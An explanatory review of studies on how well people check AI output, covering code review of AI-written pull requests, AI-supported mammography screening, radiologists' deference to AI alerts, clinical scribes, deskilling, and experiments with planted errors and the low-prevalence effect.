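Logs don't record what a reviewer does between opening a change and approving it, so researchers have to ask reviewers. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. 77.8% reported more pull requests needing review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent objected to AI-written work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

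The 77.8% is a share of respondents, not an increase in volume. The sample probably leans towards busy projects, because the researchers recruited some respondents from repositories they knew had pull requests from agents. People with complaints may also have been more willing to answer.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same 239 people, covers what happens during a review. Respondents ranked eight activities by time spent, with 1 meaning the most, once for human-written changes and once for AI-written ones.

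| Activity | Average rank for AI-written changes | Shift from human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about difficult logic | 3.18 | none |
| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.38 | up 0.49 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code | 3.42 | up 0.44 |
| Understanding the intent from the description | 4.01 | down 1.03 |
| Running the code | 4.91 | up 1.08 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 5.30 | down 0.55 |
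| Coordinating with others | 5.74 | up 0.38 |
| Writing feedback | 6.06 | down 0.81 |

With AI-written changes, reviewers put more of their effort into testing what the code does and less into understanding what the author meant or explaining what should change. That makes sense if the author can't explain the code or if AI also wrote the description. But the table ranks activities relative to each other, so testing could move up because reviewers spend less time on feedback. The table doesn't show that any activity takes more minutes or that reviews take longer overall.

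Some of what moved down also has value beyond the change under review. Feedback teaches less experienced developers how a project works, but some respondents said they had stopped explaining their reasoning on AI-written changes because they doubted anyone would learn from it. Reviews that teach less may be quicker now but leave the project with fewer capable reviewers later. Attention to design also has lasting value, since poor design tends to cause trouble long after a change has passed its tests.

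Respondents also described themselves as stricter with AI-written changes. If part of a change probably works but they can't verify it in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said they usually approved because they had reasoned through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes, where they relied more on tests.

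These answers are hard to reconcile with the doubling of silent approvals for the typical reviewer at one company. The two groups differ, and open-source maintainers have more freedom to refuse work than employees whose managers want output to double. Reviewers may also hold AI-written code to a stricter standard in principle but abandon that standard when thirty changes are waiting. An experiment cited by Rahman and colleagues is another reason not to treat the answers as a record of behaviour. Singh and colleagues told 385 developers that a proposed revision came from a person or from AI, and found that the label had no clear effect on whether they accepted it.

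### Erosion, or scarce attention put to better use

On the pessimistic reading of these records, human oversight of code is declining. At He and colleagues' company, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and most of the remaining reviews contained no comments. In open-source AI projects, comments did not keep pace with the growth in code. A company may still say that people review its code, even though many changes now get only a click of approval or no human review at all.

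The company's reviewers wrote comments on about two thirds more pull requests in April 2026 than in early 2025. On an optimistic reading, they chose the risky ones and let automation handle the rest, which may have been a better use of their time than reviewing nearly everything. Respondents to the survey do say they sort by risk. 73.6% would probably accept a low-risk AI-written cleanup without further explanation if the automated tests pass, but only 5.4% would do so for security-sensitive code. Two thirds won't start reviewing an AI-written change until it has passed its tests, and about half put off very large ones that the author hasn't broken up.

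Which reading is right depends on how many faults the unreviewed changes contain. If the 11% of changes that used to go without human review had been chosen at random, they would have contained 11% of the faults. To do no worse now, the 32% that go unreviewed would have to contain no more than that same share. An unreviewed change would then have to be only about a quarter as likely to be faulty as a reviewed one. This calculation assumes that reviewers are as thorough as before, which the silent approvals put in doubt, and that AI reviewers catch nothing. The more faults AI reviewers catch, the less carefully the changes that skip human review have to be chosen, but trials need to test whether these tools relieve people of this work.

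Such good selection is possible but would be surprising at this company. Maintenance work, such as tests, documentation and updates to outside software, made up only about a sixth of pull requests in early 2025 and grew no faster than the rest. That wasn't enough obviously safe work to account for the unreviewed third, unless many of the changes that He and colleagues couldn't classify were also routine. The company's figures therefore fit the pessimistic reading better on coverage and depth. They don't show that more faults per change reached customers, because nobody audited the changes that people had skipped.

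He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and to track which code people no longer review. Without a rule for which changes can skip review, the ones that go unreviewed may just be those that arrive when everyone is busy.

Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose testing whether anyone understands the code. In a comprehension audit, an independent expert picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they have to stop developing and releasing it until they can. The audits need not be numerous to uncover a widespread problem. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

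1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the work is failing, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, and if 5% is failing, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. No AI company has tried the scheme yet, and an engineer who can explain her code may still have missed a bug in it. But an audit could reveal whether someone who approved a change without comment had understood it, which can't be determined from the time stamps.

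## Clinical trials and records from medicine

At He and colleagues' company, nobody audited the code changes that people had stopped reviewing, so nobody knows how many faults were missed. Misses in breast screening are easier to count, because many of the cancers that radiologists overlook are found within a couple of years. Researchers in Sweden used these later findings to test whether AI could take over part of the work of reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) without missing more cancers.

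### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. A second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women but doubles the reading work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the procedure and reports results for the first 80,000 women.

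The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or more, but radiologists first read these scans without the marks. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

| Risk score | Women | Readers per scan | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
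|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Scans with a single reader made up 92% of the total but contained only 15% of the cancers that radiologists found. The company in He and colleagues' paper probably didn't select as well when it let a third of its code changes skip human review. In the trial, a radiologist also still examined every scan. But the table leaves out any cancers that the single reader missed, so it can't prove that dropping the second reader was safe.

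Radiologists made 83,231 readings in the standard group and 46,345 in the AI group, a fall of 44.3%. The number of readers per scan explains practically all of it. Two readings for each of the 40,024 women in the standard group come to 80,048. In the AI group, the AI failed to score 306 scans, which went to two readers as usual, so the procedure required

36,815 + 2 × 2,875 + 2 × 306 = 43,177 readings

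The difference is 36,871 readings, and the actual fall was 36,886. The remaining readings, about 3,200 in each group, are what one would expect from meetings where two radiologists reassess difficult cases.

Lång and colleagues estimate that the AI group needed 4.6 fewer months of one radiologist's work. They didn't time the readings, but assumed a rate of 50 scans an hour, or 72 seconds each. The AI could have slowed the radiologists down by giving them scores and marks to look at as well as the scan, but each reading would have had to take 80% longer, 129 seconds instead of 72, to cancel the saving. A slowdown that large is unlikely. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which readings averaged 146 seconds without AI and 149 seconds with it, too close to count as an increase.

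Other screening programmes have reduced reading in similar ways. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a 33.5% fall in Denmark. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The same review describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each scan, as is normal there. With AI, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.01. Because there was no second reading to remove, a Korean clinic can't expect the time saving seen in MASAI.

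### The cancers that screening missed

Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. Among all the women in the trial, they found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, or 29% more (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with about the same rate of false alarms (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

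Finding more cancers can harm patients through overtreatment, which is treating cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused problems. The concern is mainly with in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without. About half of the additional ones were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous, and the number of lowest-grade ones didn't increase. This mix of grades is reassuring but doesn't rule out some overtreatment.

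The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one, is a better measure of what screening misses. These cancers are the closest equivalent to escaped errors, though not all are a radiologist's fault. In earlier studies, only 20% to 30% had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed. Because the interval includes 1, the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced the number of interval cancers. The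 data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. It is calculated like this:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity, measured here as cancers found at screening divided by those plus interval cancers, was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262/(262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer, so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the additional detections. Some of these may be harmless cancers, which would raise sensitivity without reducing the number of missed cancers. Others may be small tumours that standard screening would have found in the next round. Results from later rounds would help to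 distinguish the two.

MASAI provides good evidence that AI can save a large amount of checking without a serious loss of quality. It is less certain that the result would last. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores to make use of the bias that scores create, expecting them to call women back less readily when the score was low and more readily when it was high. They warn that proof of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time.

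The trial gave the radiologists some protection against this. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to use AI, so they all kept practising the standard method. Fourteen of the 16 also had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Radiologists at a hospital that adopts the system permanently may have neither the regular practice nor the experience.

### When a radiologist sees the AI's prediction

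MASAI changed the number of readers, so its results can't isolate how AI affects a single radiologist's speed and accuracy. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. For some X-rays, radiologists saw the AI's estimate of how likely various diseases were. For others, they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. For the rest, they saw both or neither.

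Radiologists took an average of 154 seconds per patient when they had neither, and the AI's predictions added about 6 seconds, or 4%. Adding 4% to each reading would barely change MASAI's saving, but every X-ray in this experiment still had one reader, so the radiologists spent more time overall.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so following it would have helped most of them. The radiologists did take its predictions into account, and seeing them reduced the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%.

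Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it rated a disease very unlikely, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already correctly confident that the patient didn't have the disease.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI. Their model uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that allows separate pieces of evidence to be added together:

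new log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × radiologist's own log-odds

A radiologist who combined the AI's prediction with her own judgement perfectly would give each a weight of 1 and count only what the prediction adds to what she already knows. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's prediction and 0.88 for their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had examined.

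Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply those odds by four. With the estimated weights, she raises her answer to about 30%. She should have stayed at 20% if the AI only detected a shadow she had already considered, and gone up to 50% if it found something completely new. She therefore overreacts in the first case and underreacts in the second. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would fix only the second mistake and make the first one worse.

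The AI made these predictions itself, whereas in some experiments researchers plant wrong suggestions to see whether they mislead radiologists. The results show that AI can lower accuracy on some cases even among people who, on average, trust it too little.

Agarwal and colleagues then used their data to work out whether the AI, a radiologist, or both should read each X-ray. The best choice was usually one or the other, and rarely both. For one common finding, the most accurate arrangement involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, saving about half the cost of their time.

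This would save time much as MASAI did, because people would do fewer readings. But it would go further, since nearly half of the X-rays would have no radiologist checking them for that finding. The evidence is weaker, because Agarwal and colleagues calculated the result without trying it in a hospital. The result also depends on the standard of accuracy. When they compared each radiologist's answers with the average opinion of the other participants instead of that of the five specialists, the AI was better than only 43% of radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve average accuracy under this standard either.

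Agarwal and colleagues gave participants written instructions, a video and fifty examples of the AI's output. Radiologists who work with the same system for years have more time to learn when it is wrong, or to stop checking it.

### Five years of hospital records

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied records of 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal. A large hospital system introduced an AI tool at its eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area and moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue, while scans without an alert keep their place.

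In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's alerts. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or may have begun to defer to the AI. The software's display also improved during the study, which may have made correct alerts easier to confirm.

The fall in rejected alerts could be good or bad, depending on how many alerts are false. If, hypothetically, 15 of every 100 were false, a radiologist who rejected 30 would be rejecting at least 15 real clots, and one who rejected 12 would be accepting at least 3 false alarms. If only 5 were false, rejecting 12 would still mean rejecting at least 7 real clots. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these cases without an independent check of who was right.

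Follow-up scans provide a partial check on clots that radiologists diagnosed but the AI hadn't flagged. When the patient had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot 54% of the time. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan that soon, and they were probably not typical.

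The records also include how often radiologists moved their mouse over an alert, a rough sign of attention. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the clots the AI flagged. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered rarely (8% of alerts) and among those who hovered often (45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hovered rarely were bypassing the AI, while those who hovered often were examining its alerts closely. A hospital that monitored only how often its radiologists disagreed with the AI could therefore mistake ignoring the alerts for checking them carefully.

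Conclusions about time are harder to draw. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, while the number of scans rose by 16% and the number per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI made the work more efficient. But most of those 3.6 hours could be spent waiting for the scanner or in the queue, in which case a radiologist could take twice as long to read each scan without noticeably changing the total.

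The near-doubling isn't clear evidence of faster work either. Ten scans a month is about one every two working days, a small part of most radiologists' jobs. If the two increases cover the same period, the number of radiologists reading these scans each month must have fallen by about 40%, so the hospitals may just have assigned the scans to fewer radiologists. Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged after the AI was introduced, which is evidence against a large increase in serious mistakes. But deaths have so many causes that a modest increase in missed clots might not noticeably change the rates.

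### Treatment decisions, messages and notes

A language model gives doctors more to check than the AI tools in these studies, which flag something on an image, because doctors have to read the text it produces. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), physicians decided how to manage patients described in written cases. Those with a language model scored 6.5 points higher for their reasoning than those without one and took 119 seconds longer per case.

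Two extra minutes per case would add up to about 40 minutes over 20 cases. That time might be well spent if the better reasoning prevents a harmful treatment, but not if the extra points come from mentioning more options that nobody would pursue. The total time also doesn't show whether physicians spent the two minutes writing prompts, checking the answers or thinking harder about the patient.

Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) studied physicians whose electronic record system offered drafted replies to patients' messages. The physicians spent more time reading and sent longer replies, and the time they spent replying didn't measurably fall. This makes sense if they had to read both the patient's message and the draft, then correct the draft to fit what they knew about the patient. Such replies should be a more favourable case for AI assistance because they are short and the physician usually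 knows the patient, but a two-line answer also takes little time to type, so AI can't save much.

Longer replies may still be worth having if patients find them clearer or more considerate. Time logs can't show whether patients do, or whether a physician has sent a draft containing wrong advice.

Clinical notes take longer to write than messages, so AI can save more time on them. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe modestly reduced the time physicians spent on notes, while the other made no measurable difference. Physicians also reported occasional mistakes in the drafts that could affect a patient's care.

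The time a physician spends on a note includes writing, checking and correcting it. Suppose a physician used to spend eight minutes on a note and now spends three minutes reading the scribe's draft and two correcting it. She saves three minutes. A colleague who signs the draft after a one-minute glance saves seven, which looks better if only time is measured. But any drug error he misses stays in the record, where another doctor may rely on it months later. Counting the remaining errors would require comparing signed notes with recordings of the visits, because doctors can report only the mistakes they noticed.

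### Whether the skill to check fades

A doctor can catch an AI's mistakes only if she could have recognised the problem herself. Bainbridge worried that plant operators would lose this ability once machines did most of the work. Colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, provides an early test of this concern. AI can point out polyps on the video as the doctor moves the camera. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, rates the evidence that AI helps with tasks of this kind as strongest for colonoscopy and breast screening, because it includes randomised trials for both.

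Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied clinics in Poland that had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies but still did some without it. In these unassisted examinations, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of patients than they had before the clinics introduced AI.

The fall could mean that the doctors' skill had faded, but the study didn't randomise exposure to AI. It compared different patients at different times, so a change in who came for examination, or in how busy the clinics were, could also explain some of the fall. The doctors may also have kept their skill and changed their habits. A doctor used to the AI drawing a box around each polyp may search less actively when it is switched off. That habit might be reversed quickly by a reminder or a few weeks without AI, while lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

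The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, which differs somewhat from how well they supervised the AI. Supervising it means noticing the polyps it misses and rejecting its false alarms. Doctors who have become worse at spotting polyps unaided would probably do this less well too, but these results don't show how much. The results also don't cover trainees who have used AI from the start and may never learn to spot polyps unaided.

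A stronger test would randomly assign doctors, not patients, to several months with or without AI and then have both groups examine the same recorded videos unaided. If the AI group did worse, hospitals would have a reason to schedule regular sessions without AI, much as MASAI's radiologists did by rolling a die. Those sessions would use up some of the time that AI saves, and in breast screening they would require a second reader again.

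## Experiments that test whether checkers catch errors

Experimenters can test how well people catch errors by planting some, such as a wrong figure in a report, a bug in a program or a dangerous command among an AI agent's requests. They can then count how many of these errors people catch and compare that with how long people spent looking. Missed errors are harder to count in ordinary work, because hospitals learn about some missed cancers only years later, and a software company may never find out which approved changes were faulty.

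Such an experiment also needs outputs without faults, because a checker who rejects everything catches every fault but is useless. Researchers therefore count both misses, when someone accepts a faulty output, and false alarms, when someone rejects a good one.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he knew which applicants were good enough.

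Recruiters were randomly assigned either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with AI were told how accurate it was. All recruiters practised on 12 applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results below cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for recruiters with AI combine the no-AI average and the estimated effect of each AI.

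| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score including confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. This suggests that the worse AI made people look longer, rather than that the better one made them look less. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application did not differ reliably between the groups.

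The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). In the last column, recruiters also get credit for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. Recruiters with the 75% AI did better on this measure, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

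Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says that recruiters with high-quality AI in the experiment made worse decisions than those with no AI. The table doesn't support this claim, which Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*. Collins also points out that the instructions described the two AIs in different words, such as "very well" and "well", so the recruiters may have been reacting to the wording rather than the accuracy figures.

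One can estimate which mistakes the recruiters made from how often they followed the advice:

correct decisions = AI's correct advice + AI errors corrected − correct advice overturned

For every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% AI overturned its advice 26 times. To reach about 74 correct decisions, they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 pieces of good advice. Recruiters with the 75% AI overturned its advice 47 times, which suggests they corrected about 24 of its 25 errors and overturned about 23 pieces of good advice. Correcting 24 of 25 errors is implausible for people who were right 72% of the time on their own, so the AI's accuracy on these applications may have differed from the advertised rate. But if the estimates are even roughly right, recruiters with the worse AI let fewer of its errors through and lost the benefit by rejecting more good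 advice.

Dell'Acqua's theory leaves out this second kind of mistake. In his model, a person either accepts the AI's advice or makes an effort and always gets the answer right. Decisions are therefore perfect when the AI is useless, because the person does all the work, and also when the AI is perfect. In between, people accept some wrong advice because it looks nearly certain to be right. The real recruiters were far from perfect when they made an effort. Collins notes that the 85% accurate AI would have done better without a recruiter.

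That is a good argument for automating this task, in which recruiters had little information about applicants' mathematical ability beyond what the AI had used. The argument is weaker when the human checker has information the AI lacks, such as what a client said on the phone.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how much experience protects people from following wrong suggestions. As *Augmentation or erosion* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

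| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made hardly any difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, though they were still wrong more than half the time. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right would see little difference between novices' and experts' everyday results, and might conclude it doesn't need the experts.

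The AI in this experiment was simulated, and its 30% error rate is high for a product that a hospital would buy. The table also doesn't include ratings made without a suggestion, so some of the gap between the two columns may come from right suggestions helping, as well as from wrong ones misleading.

Experience protected readers better in an experiment with brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers, who looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) with and without AI. Of the scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

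The type of error may explain part of the difference. When an AI wrongly marks an aneurysm, the reader can see where to look, and an expert may recognise a harmless variation in the vessel. A wrong overall rating doesn't direct the reader to anything specific. An omission is even harder to catch, because nothing draws attention to what is missing.

Checking works well for doctors' notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors can compare a note with what they remember of the visit, and errors were common enough to give them good reason to look. But the paper warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

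### Bugs that passed the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded the time people spent and the faults they caught when an AI agent wrote code for them. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a silent defect, a bug that those tests didn't detect, in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

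Participants readily noticed the bugs that made the tests fail, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In one task, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect:

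| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the bug, but didn't realise it | 5 |
| Recognised the bug, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the bug | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), participants did some checking beyond the required tests, yet most of the bugs remained. A company that recorded only whether an engineer had tested the code would have counted nearly all of these tasks as properly reviewed.

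Participants who missed a bug rarely suspected it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the bug remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked better reflected whether they had fixed the bug. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Participants fixed 75% of the instances of the refund bug but 8% of those of another bug, so a different choice of bugs could have produced a very different average.

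Halfway through the experiment, participants saw which of their first three solutions had worked. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check, but their checks more often targeted the right problem, and they were better at recognising a bug when they saw it. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions. The improvement may have come from learning that they had missed something, from practice, or from both.

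A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result should be tested in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

### Errors in written answers

Written answers may be even harder to check, because they can't be tested by running them like code. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with answers from GPT-5 and asked them whether each answer was correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch.

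Participants judged the AI's answer correctly an estimated 71% to 81% of the time when it was right, depending on its length, but only 25% to 54% of the time when it was wrong. The low end is below the 50% expected from guessing because participants tended to agree with the AI.

Checkers did best with answers of medium length, but the seven wrong answers were divided among three lengths. With so few questions at each length, the effect of length is hard to separate from the difficulty of those particular questions.

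*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they find hard to judge). Participants gave an estimate before and after interacting with a language model. They also shifted towards the model's guess, though less when it was wrong. There was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone.

AI assistance doesn't always lead people to repeat the AI's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence and was wrong more often than right. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On those the AI had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The assistance therefore did no measurable harm where the AI was wrong, but it also did little to help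 people find the AI's errors.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Participants in these experiments saw far more errors than a good AI makes. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in Friedman and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the answers were wrong. As errors become rarer, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe and colleagues documented it in visual search in 2005. It is a particular concern when people look for tumours on X-rays or weapons in luggage.

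In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. As cancerous cells became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

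Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Suppose that a checker forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. For good outputs, the impressions average 0, and for faulty ones they average d, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A larger d means that she is better at telling them apart. If a share q of outputs is faulty, she minimises the total cost of her mistakes by rejecting an output when her impression exceeds

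d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − q)/q × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The rarer the faults, the more suspicious an output has to look before she rejects it. If d is 2 and both mistakes cost the same, the results are:

| Faulty outputs | Faults missed | Good outputs rejected | Missed faults per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% | 9 |

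Her ability to recognise a fault is the same in every row. She misses a larger share of errors as the AI improves because a slightly suspicious output is then much more likely to be a good one. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the number of errors she misses falls only to about a sixth of what it was. It would fall less if the remaining errors were harder to recognise, which would lower d.

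A high miss rate can therefore be sensible if misses and false alarms do equal harm, but they usually don't. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the checker in the second row should reject outputs at the same level of suspicion as in the first row, and she would then miss only 16% of faults. The students in the cell experiment knew what proportion of cells were cancerous and received course credit, so they had no strong reason to treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, but a hospital has to give its staff such a reason.

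Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote among students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did when 10% of the cells were cancerous. If each of three people independently has a chance p of recognising a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two do is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If independent checkers each recognise fewer than half of the cancerous cells, a majority vote recognises even fewer. When each checker recognises 48.9%, the majority recognises only 48.4%. If one person's suspicion were enough to trigger a closer look, two independent checkers would catch 74%, but they would also raise more false alarms. In practice, the gain would be smaller because people tend to overlook the same difficult cases.

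The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to catch errors as they keep watching. It is separate from the difficulty of spotting rare errors, which is there from the start of a shift. The experiments with AI output were too short and contained too many errors to show whether it affects someone who approves nearly faultless work all day. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment became physically calmer as the session went on, according to their smartwatches, but caught more bugs in the second half. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were about as accurate on their last 16 applications as on the 16 before. The best evidence for the decrement still comes from the older laboratory research that Klein and Feltmate reviewed.

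### When more time catches more errors

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the bug and testing the repair, which people who missed it never had to do. The experimenters also didn't control how long people spent, so catching a bug may have made a task longer, just as spending longer may have helped people catch it. The difference therefore doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have caught the defects they missed.

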